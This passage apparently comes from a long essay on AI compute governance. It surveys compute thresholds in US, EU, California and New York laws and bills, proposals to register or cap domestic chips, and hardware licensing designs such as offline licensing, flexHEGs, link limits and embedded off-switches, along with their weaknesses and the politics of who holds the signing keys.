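*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism seems right for any rule meant to last a decade. It is a weaker objection to a rule that officials revise every year, though it is then unclear whether they will raise or lower the threshold.

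### The frontier moves up too

Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A government that fears only the newest abilities can raise its threshold at the same pace, from 10^26 operations to about 6 × 10^28 over four years. A government that wants to keep covering the abilities of the first year would have to lower its threshold to 1.2 × 10^24 over the same period. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 50,000, so which abilities officials fear matters far more than the exact rate of progress.

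A fixed threshold would cover more and more companies without getting better at preventing what it was meant to prevent. Raising the threshold, as officials did for computer exports in the 1990s, would reverse this expansion.

How safe that would be depends on how much of a head start defenders get. For hacking, AISI measured 4 to 7 months, which is not long for a hospital or a water company.

How widely anyone can use an ability also still depends on how many chips they have. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run models is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. The biggest data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 4.5 million RTX 4090s. Even after a model becomes public, a rule on data centres still addresses the risk that someone will run a million AI hackers or researchers at once, but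 it does little about a single person who needs only a few good answers from one copy.

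## 2023 to 2026: how far down laws and bills on AI models reach

In the first step of the slide argument, legislators keep lowering a training threshold until it covers nearly all models. Governments have had such thresholds since October 2023. So far they have withdrawn one, narrowed others and lowered none, but members of Congress have proposed much heavier duties for the companies above the threshold.

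### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's order required reports from both AI developers and owners of hardware. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and power. A cluster counted if it could do 10^20 operations a second and had a network faster than 100 gigabits a second linking its machines. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so the computing threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, or 300,000 RTX 4090s.

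For nearly 15 months the United States had a rule on domestic AI hardware. It was introduced together with the rule on models, so it was not a response to that rule's failure. It required only a declaration, and its threshold was far above any home computer. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version, with quarterly reports and a network speed threshold of 300 gigabits per second, that would have covered fewer clusters, but the agency never finalized it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026 sets up only a voluntary vetting scheme for advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

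### The two European thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer does not need the European Commission's permission to release the model, but must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers or make them withdraw a model.

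Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 set a much lower threshold for ordinary general-purpose models. If a model can generate text, speech, images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 operations, its developer must normally document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. At the rate assumed earlier for a gaming card, 31 cards could do that much computing in a year. The European rules therefore covered most of the serious general-purpose models from the start, as well as frontier models. However, the duties at the lower threshold are paperwork, and the Act excuses open-weight developers from part of it. The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 in its draft guidelines, and raised it tenfold after consulting the industry and the public.

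Critics have more reason to worry about the Commission's power to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold without a new Act. The Commission can also decide that a particular model below the threshold carries systemic risk.

### California and New York

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The first version would have reached smaller models over time, because it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, however little compute it took. Legislators removed that second clause and added a condition that training had to cost more than $100 million.

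The final bill would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. It also reached hardware. Operators of clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that a rule based on size and cost could give false reassurance, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The critics start from the same premise, but a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which keeps the 10^26 threshold. It applies most duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and has no rule on clusters.

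New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models distilled from a frontier model and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
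|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 operations a second | Report training, safety tests and clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million training cost | Safety plan, audits, shutdown; customer checks by cluster operators | Vetoed September 2024 |
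| California SB 53 | 10^26; most duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26; main duties above $500 million revenue | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |

The American thresholds already miss strong models. On Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, GPT-5 would be covered only by the European threshold of 10^25, and Kimi K2.5 would not be covered by either the European or the American thresholds. If the prediction were right, legislators should be starting to lower the thresholds by now. They have not, but three years is a short time, and the main reason may be that AI companies lobby well.

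### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four others on 23 July 2026. It would keep the 10^26 threshold and, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, divide developers into three tiers by size, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

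| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Follow a published safety framework; undergo an annual audit; register |
| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

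The bill would license only the verifiers. Developers would not need permission to train or release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or approaching danger that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. Wilful violations could bring ten years in prison. The government would have much of the power that licensing would give it, but officials would have to act and justify their decision to stop a model, whereas under licensing the developer would have to wait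 for approval.

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, taking into account better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Anyone worried about a particular ability would see those trends as reasons to lower the compute threshold, but the official could not do so without a new law. The drafters evidently considered algorithmic progress and still ruled out lowering the thresholds. This clause is the strongest evidence in laws and bills on AI models against the slide argument's prediction, though it comes from a bill, and a later Congress could change it.

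A suspension order would cover altered copies of the model, including compressed ones, and later models trained largely on its output (distillation). But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no such connection who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them at home. Trahan's summary lists no duty for the makers, sellers or owners of chips.

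### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and suspend particular accounts. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model already in use causes catastrophic harm.

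The bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Because the compute threshold is in dollars, the amount of compute needed to reach it rises as prices fall. If rental prices have fallen in line with chip prices, $100 million bought about 2.7 × 10^26 operations by mid-2026, up from 10^26 in early 2024. Officials would update the definitions every year and could reverse this increase.

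The bill's duties fall on developers and would not reach chips. They would still be a problem for open-weight models, because a covered company that published the weights of its best models could not switch off other people's copies, so it might not be able to comply. To make the switch work on those copies, Congress would have to require one in the hardware, which is the step critics expect. The bill does not do this, and its revenue test would exclude most open-weight developers.

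### Bills that would require approval or testing first

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar discussed blocking unsafe models, but only those with the most advanced capabilities. Stan reported that a company could have challenged a refusal in federal court and that the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. Another idea was to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody could check whether the proposal included hardware rules. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

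An older bill comes closer to hardware. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, releasing open-source systems would count as deployment, and the government's plan for a permanent system would have to include proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. The bill would not itself impose that monitoring, but it would put the subject on the agenda for the next law, which is how critics expect controls to spread to hardware. The Energy Secretary could also change the 10^26 definition, but only with Congress's approval, according to Congress Docket.

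Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill, a ban on superintelligence that they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would then require federal approval, a licence in the full sense, before anyone deployed an advanced system.

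The ban depends on what a system can do, so it has no lower limit on compute. Office of Sen. Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary from the day of the announcement, says the ban also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. In principle, the ban would apply to such a system even on a home computer. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' press release, says that the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and that individuals could face 20 years in prison. The only hardware measure it mentions is export controls, as a tool of foreign policy. Neither document explains how officials would find a forbidden model on a private machine, a question Howard and Shavit raised in 2023.

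Six months earlier, Sanders had introduced a domestic hardware rule, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. It would cover sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", without giving a figure, and sites above 20 megawatts that have very dense or liquid-cooled servers. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, 20 megawatts supplies roughly 13,000 H100-equivalents. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required the government to review and approve AI products before release. The bill would therefore use a freeze on hardware to get licensing of models, whereas in the slide argument controls on models come first and lead to controls on hardware.

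The same bill contains the broadest definition of hardware in any of these proposals. Its export ban would apply to all semiconductors and every product containing them, including computers, but only if they are shipped for AI data centres or for large-scale training and deployment in countries without comparable laws. A laptop for a student abroad would meet the definition but would not be banned. Future legislators could extend the ban to such laptops by deleting the few words that limit it by intended use.

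None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence ban that month, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas would reach a final law. Wiener, who won a House seat in November, will bring an agenda of transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and fines. His plan, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), does not include the duty on computing clusters that he once put in SB 1047.

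### Proposals to control chips at home

Outside Congress, several people have asked for control of domestic chips outright, and their limits differ enormously.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model law in April 2024. It would have created a federal agency to require permits for the most dangerous class of AI systems and keep a register of high-performance AI chips. People who bought, sold or moved these chips would have had to report to the register. This duty applied to individual chips, so in effect it began at a single H100.

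In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. Below the caps, clusters that can do more than 10^18 operations a second, about 1,000 H100s, would come under supervision, with some of the rules built into the chips. A cluster that size is well beyond a home or a typical university department, but within reach of a medium-sized company.

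The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025 with a far lower limit. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. If gaming cards counted towards the total, 48 RTX 4090s would reach the limit. A small animation studio might exceed it, though a single gamer would not come close.

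The limit follows from the treaty's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s at top speed do about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, so a hidden cluster just under the limit would need two years to reach the banned amount, and more than six at a realistic 30% of top speed. Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after four years 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 8 × 10^25, slightly more than GPT-5 took. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

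| Proposal | Limit | H100 equivalents | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 | Report the cluster |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 | Check customers |
| Sanders moratorium, 2026 | 20 megawatts, or any site working "at scale" | About 13,000 | No building or upgrading |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^18 operations a second | 1,000 | Supervision |
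| Draft treaty, 2025 | 16 H100s | 16 | Monitored facility |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Each high-performance chip | 1 | Report sales and transfers |

No government has adopted any of the last three. The small limits come mostly from authors with more ambitious aims, and did not grow out of larger limits that had failed. A government that adopted the treaty's aim of nobody building superintelligence would need a limit something like the treaty's.

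Even the treaty leaves home computers alone, which is a choice about how much risk to accept. Sixteen H100s can run many copies of a fairly large open-weight model. The treaty leaves that much computing unsupervised because it relies, as Barnett does, on strict controls on training.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out the main alternative to setting a threshold for each model. They would attach duties to a company, for instance one that spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, including how it guards its model weights and uses unreleased models internally, and that model thresholds are poorly suited to addressing this.

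A spending threshold avoids the mechanism behind the slide argument because it keeps covering the same large companies no matter how cheap training becomes. The government also has less need to track chips, since a company that spends a billion dollars has accounts to examine and employees and investors to question. The FRONTIER Act's three tiers partly apply this idea, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act use revenue in much the same way.

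A spending rule would not cover a 50-person company that trained a model able to help a beginner make a pathogen. A legislature worried about such a model would face the objection Newsom raised in 2024, that smaller models may be dangerous too. Regulating companies makes sense if the largest developers will reach each dangerous ability well before anyone else and society will use that time to prepare. For hacking, that time may be too short.

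The FRONTIER Act's large tier covers only developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell would therefore owe only the lightest duties, although it might well be working directly on superintelligence.

### What existing American law would allow

A president who wanted to control chips inside the United States could draw on the Defense Production Act of 1950, on which Biden based the reporting duties. The Act lets the government demand information from industry, lets the President direct how companies allocate scarce materials, and forbids people to hoard materials that the President has designated as scarce, even for home use. Trump used the hoarding provision for masks and other medical supplies in 2020. To control general distribution in the civilian market, a president must first find that the material is scarce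 and essential to national defence. This requirement suits a shortage of chips much better than a fear of what people might do with them. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically.

The government could also restrict AI chips through trade law. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Factories abroad make most advanced AI chips, so a limit on imported graphics cards would soon limit what Americans could buy. Separate rules let the Commerce Department ban technology with ties to hostile countries, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Those rules could keep Chinese AI chips off the American market, but not Nvidia's.

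The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the closest thing to a checkpoint for home computers. Makers of computers and graphics cards must show that their products meet its limits on radio interference before selling them. Since 2022 the FCC has used this approval system to keep new Huawei and ZTE equipment out of the country on security grounds, under a law that Congress passed for the purpose. Since it lost the broadcast-flag case, the FCC would probably need another such law to refuse to approve a graphics card because of the AI models it can run.

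## 2024 to 2026: designs for chips that need a licence to run

Since 2024 researchers have published designs for chips that slow down or stop when their owner has no valid licence. This licence is a small computer file that the chip reads, separate from the export licence that a seller applies for. The chip enforces the licence itself, whereas officials have to find out when a company breaks a law on AI models. The early designs were mainly a response to smuggling, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for technical ideas to support its export rules.

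### Offline licensing

James Petrie worked out the simplest version in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). He calls it offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection, so someone can carry the licence file into a sealed-off data centre.

The regulator signs every licence with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures, so an owner who reads the key out of the chip still cannot forge licences.

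Each licence contains the identity number of one chip, a number of its own, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second. The chip then follows these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
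3. It records the number as used, in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle.
5. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more calculations.

The chip's identity number prevents an owner from running a thousand chips on one licence, and the licence number prevents the owner from using a licence twice.

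Petrie's licence has no expiry date, so an owner could save up licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after the owner proves that it has used the old ones. Other versions have an expiry date. For example, *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a signed budget whose expiry date the chip checks by itself. An expiry date works only if the chip has a clock that its owner cannot set back.

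*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports another version, from the research institute RAND, in which a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its speed. An H100 would then do about 10 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a thirtieth of what an RTX 4090 does.

### A fleet with monthly licences

Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s and the regulator issues each chip a licence for 30 days of continuous work, about 4.7 × 10^15 cycles. All the chips load their licences on 1 June. On 15 June an inspector finds only 800 of the chips.

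The regulator cannot switch off the 200 missing chips, because whoever has them can block any stop signal. They keep working for the rest of June. On 1 July the regulator signs new licences for the other 800 chips but refuses them for the missing 200, which stop when their meters reach zero. At 30% of top speed, 200 H100s do about 8 × 10^22 operations in 15 days, which is below the 10^23 threshold for the EU's lightest duties on general-purpose models. If the regulator had issued year-long licences in January, the missing chips could have run until the end of December and done about 10^24.

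Shorter licences therefore limit the damage, but a chip needs more of them. In Petrie's design each used licence takes up a little permanent memory, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Sixty monthly licences over five years might fit, but 1,800 daily ones would not. Short licences also make honest customers more likely to lose the use of their chips if the regulator's office closes for a week.

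The regulator could also refuse all 1,000 renewals, and the company's computing would stop within a month without anyone entering the building. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes offline licensing for this purpose and calls it a "pause button". A central authority would grant or deny new budgets depending on current risks and the owner's legal status and safety record. A file format for catching smugglers could therefore also be used to halt AI development, with no changes to the chip.

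### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A meter that counts clock cycles can only allow or stop all work on a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a device, called a flexHEG, that could apply more detailed rules. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report.

In a flexHEG, the AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All data going into or out of the AI chip passes through this processor, which can keep records, compare them with a set of rules and block work that breaks the rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

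Suppose a rule caps training at 10^26 operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind every partial result and attaches a signed receipt when it sends that result to another chip. The next processor adds its own count. If 10,000 chips have each contributed 9.9 × 10^21 operations, the receipts add up to 9.9 × 10^25, and the processors would soon block further training of that model. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that counting is harder in practice, because chips combine each other's results and processors could count the same operations twice.

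Rules can also change after the sale. The device might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Some work, such as very large training runs, might need a time-limited operating licence, which the authority could decline to renew. A chip without one could fall back on an irrevocable baseline of permitted uses, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a "bill of rights". The baseline would cover small clusters with slow outside connections, and particular programs that authorities had signed as safe. Because the baseline would be irrevocable, nobody could reliably fix a loophole in it later.

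The device cannot detect how people use an answer. A chip that searches software for flaws does the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them.

Some of the parts exist. The H100's confidential computing feature encrypts a customer's work and gives signed evidence of which software is running. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it did not cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. They think an early flexHEG could use a special network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of the sealed enclosure. A version that could resist a hostile government might take several years.

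### Limits on links between chips

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield had suggested a chip with fast connections to only a few others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build one. In the first, the maker groups chips into a fixed pod whose members exchange data quickly with each other and very slowly with anything else. In the second, each chip checks the identity of every chip it connects to and stops adding connections at a maximum number, which only an authority can raise.

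BIS once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second on communication outside the pod. Sharing one full set of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 requires moving about 1.3 terabytes, which takes about 22 minutes at that speed and 1.5 seconds over an H100's dedicated links. Ordinary training shares gradients after every step, so the limit would make it impractically slow. But DiLoCo shares them only every 500 steps or so, which would bring the average delay under three seconds a step. A link limit therefore becomes less effective as engineers get better at training over slow connections.

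Pods also need a way to replace chips in their fixed set without admitting extra ones, because chips in large clusters fail regularly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has yet worked out which limit would stop frontier training and still allow large scientific simulations.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

If a chip has a single lock, an attacker only has to defeat that one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential task such as adding numbers or routing data.

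When the chip powers up, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, which returns a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature, raises its allowance, and lowers it with each operation. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure the circuit from outside.

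Makers would have to build these blocks into new chips and test them thoroughly, since a faulty block could disable a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran language models. Cutting one shared store of data to an eighth of its size made the chip read prompts up to 80% more slowly but hardly affected how fast it wrote answers. Adding delays to the same store slowed the writing by 80%. The extra circuitry would be tiny. So far this is only a simulation. Other programs that use memory in the same way would presumably slow down too.

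### What exists and what needs new chips

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table uses these ratings.

| Design | What exists | What is missing | Chips already sold | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Signed firmware; Intel sells licences that unlock features of its server processors | A tamper-resistant meter and a body to issue licences | Could get it in an update, if owners install it | Requires R&D |
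| FlexHEG | Confidential computing on data-centre chips | Guarantee processor, sealed enclosure, methods of counting | Could get a weaker version around the server | Requires R&D |
| Link limits | Fast links within groups of chips | The limit itself | Could get limits in network equipment | Speculative on the chip, near-term outside it |
| Off-switches | Standard circuit parts | A new chip design | Could not get them | Requires R&D |

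Petrie hoped in 2024 that an update could bring offline licensing to existing chips within a year, because the H100 appeared from Nvidia's documents to have the necessary security features already. Two years later the idea was still classed as research. Smugglers also have no reason to install such an update. Petrie proposes making installation a condition of buying more chips, which works on companies that buy openly.

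The same taxonomy gives an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop designs built into the hardware, and another four years before enough chips have the feature. If work had begun in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and early 2034.

Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, unlocked chips would provide less than 4% of the total four years after makers switched to locked ones, though there would still be many of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and each year makers delay the switch adds more unlocked ones.

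### Who holds the signing key

Each of these licence-based designs needs someone to sign the licences. Petrie thinks it should not be the chipmaker, which might approve too much to avoid annoying its customers. But the chipmaker still holds the key that signs the chip's firmware, and anyone who obtained that key could replace the licensing software.

A thief with the regulator's key could license any number of chips. If someone destroyed the key and all its copies, every chip that depended on it would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several bodies to sign together. The number of signatures required matters a great deal. Suppose that each of three agencies has a 1% chance in a given year of having its key stolen and, separately, a 1% chance of being unable to sign.

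| Who must sign | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 1% | 1% |
| All three agencies | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of the three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of three signatures is better on both counts than relying on one agency. The figures assume that the agencies fail independently, which would not be true if all three answered to the same president or used the same software.

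Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) rejects the whole approach. It notes that the company's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and to the Clipper chip. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, and its complaint about secret backdoors does not apply to designs that are meant to be published in full. Its concern about a single point of failure is sound, though. Longer licences reduce the risk by allowing more time for repairs, but they also give thieves more time to use stolen chips.

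Foreign buyers have another reason to object, because an American authority could shut down their data centres. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share control, but nobody has worked out the details. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls remote disablement politically speculative for this reason.

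### Telling AI work from other work

A law on AI would ideally restrict only AI. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests on ten kinds of model, but the users in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well the method works on users who are.

Even with 95% accuracy, most flags could be wrong. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 jobs in a data centre are AI training and that the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. An inspector could investigate them, but a chip that stopped work automatically would mostly stop other work, such as weather forecasts and engineering simulations.

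Petrie's offline licensing counts clock cycles without distinguishing AI from other work, so a physicist needs a licence as much as an AI company does. It is the easiest of the designs to build, but it also restricts the most.

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling the RTX 3060, a gaming card, with a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it to roughly half speed, because miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. Nvidia soon accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash published software that defeated the limiter on most of the later cards. Nvidia dropped the limiter after Ethereum stopped relying on mining that September. The episode shows that a chipmaker can restrict one kind of program on ordinary graphics cards, and that owners with money at stake will work hard to remove the restriction.

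Chipmakers, as well as governments, may have a motive to try again. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have broken Nvidia's terms of service by buying gaming cards in bulk to train AI, and that a chipmaker might want hardware that prevents this.

### Tampering, and chips without a lock

Makers normally protect a chip on its owner's behalf, but a licensing chip has to resist its owner, who can keep it in a laboratory for years. The weak points include faulty firmware, inaccurate meters, physical alteration of the circuits, and changes secretly made during design or manufacture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that better security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole AI chip, which no company wants to do while competing for sales. It also cites one security expert who said that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got their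 hands on.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that an imperfect lock is enough to deter companies and criminal groups if breaking it costs more than obeying it. A government could open up individual chips, but doing so for thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might notice the damage. This standard seems reasonable for a rule against giant training runs, which need thousands of chips, but it would be a poor one for a danger that a single chip could cause.

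Licensing locks can't control chips built without them. Petrie and colleagues concede that any country able to make AI chips could leave an agreement by making them without the guarantee processor. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international controls and found offline licensing in three, kill switches in four and limits on links in five. Their analysis leaves out consumer GPUs and ordinary processors, and they note that older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security.

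### Narrow rules or a general lock

Supporters expect these devices to make controls narrower, because a rule inside the chip could stop one forbidden use and allow the others, whereas an export ban blocks every use. If a seller could show that a chip would stop working for unauthorised users, governments could allow sales that they now forbid. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a list of security features and exempt exported chips that had them from new restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar case for countries that are neither close allies nor rivals, which might otherwise lose access to chips because of smuggling through their territory.

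The designers also have little interest in restricting home computers. Petrie and colleagues say that restricting small-scale computing is nearly always futile, since a determined person can find an unrestricted machine. They would always permit small clusters.

Critics can reply that the same researchers wanted rules that are easy to change. A memo on the early flexHEG idea, hosted on the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's website (2024), calls for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers" without any change to the hardware. When a government lowers a threshold in an ordinary law, it has to find the people the law newly covers. With flexHEGs it could send out an update, and the chips would apply the new figure within three months. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could, with little effort, exert great power over how people use the devices, and that a worldwide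 system could be abused. Their main safeguard is to require several major governments to approve every rule.

They also sketch how the system they advocate might spread, though not beyond data centres. Governments would first require the technology in data centres in countries that the US export rules treat as neither closest allies nor rivals. After some alarming incident, they would extend it to the data centres of frontier AI companies, and then to other data centres, in case those companies were running secret projects there. All powerful AI chips would eventually be listed on an international register.

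Extending the lock to home computers would take a separate decision to build it into gaming cards. The public would have years of warning, because makers would have to design the new cards and people would keep their old ones. A lock that only counted clock cycles would also be of little use, because any allowance large enough for games would be large enough to run a language model. Someone who plays games for four hours a day uses 120 hours of a card's time each month. At 30 tokens a second, a language model could produce about 13 million tokens in those hours.

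To stop people from running a particular model at home, the card would have to check which program it was running. The baseline rules for flexHEGs include a mild form of this check. Petrie and colleagues imagine that authorities might sign the most popular models as safe. Most chips for running AI would then work without a licence but run only approved programs, and customers could apply for a licence to run anything else. They have data centres in mind, but a chip that runs only approved programs is very close to the locked computer Doctorow warned about in 2011.

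## 2022 to 2026: smuggling and what inspectors can check

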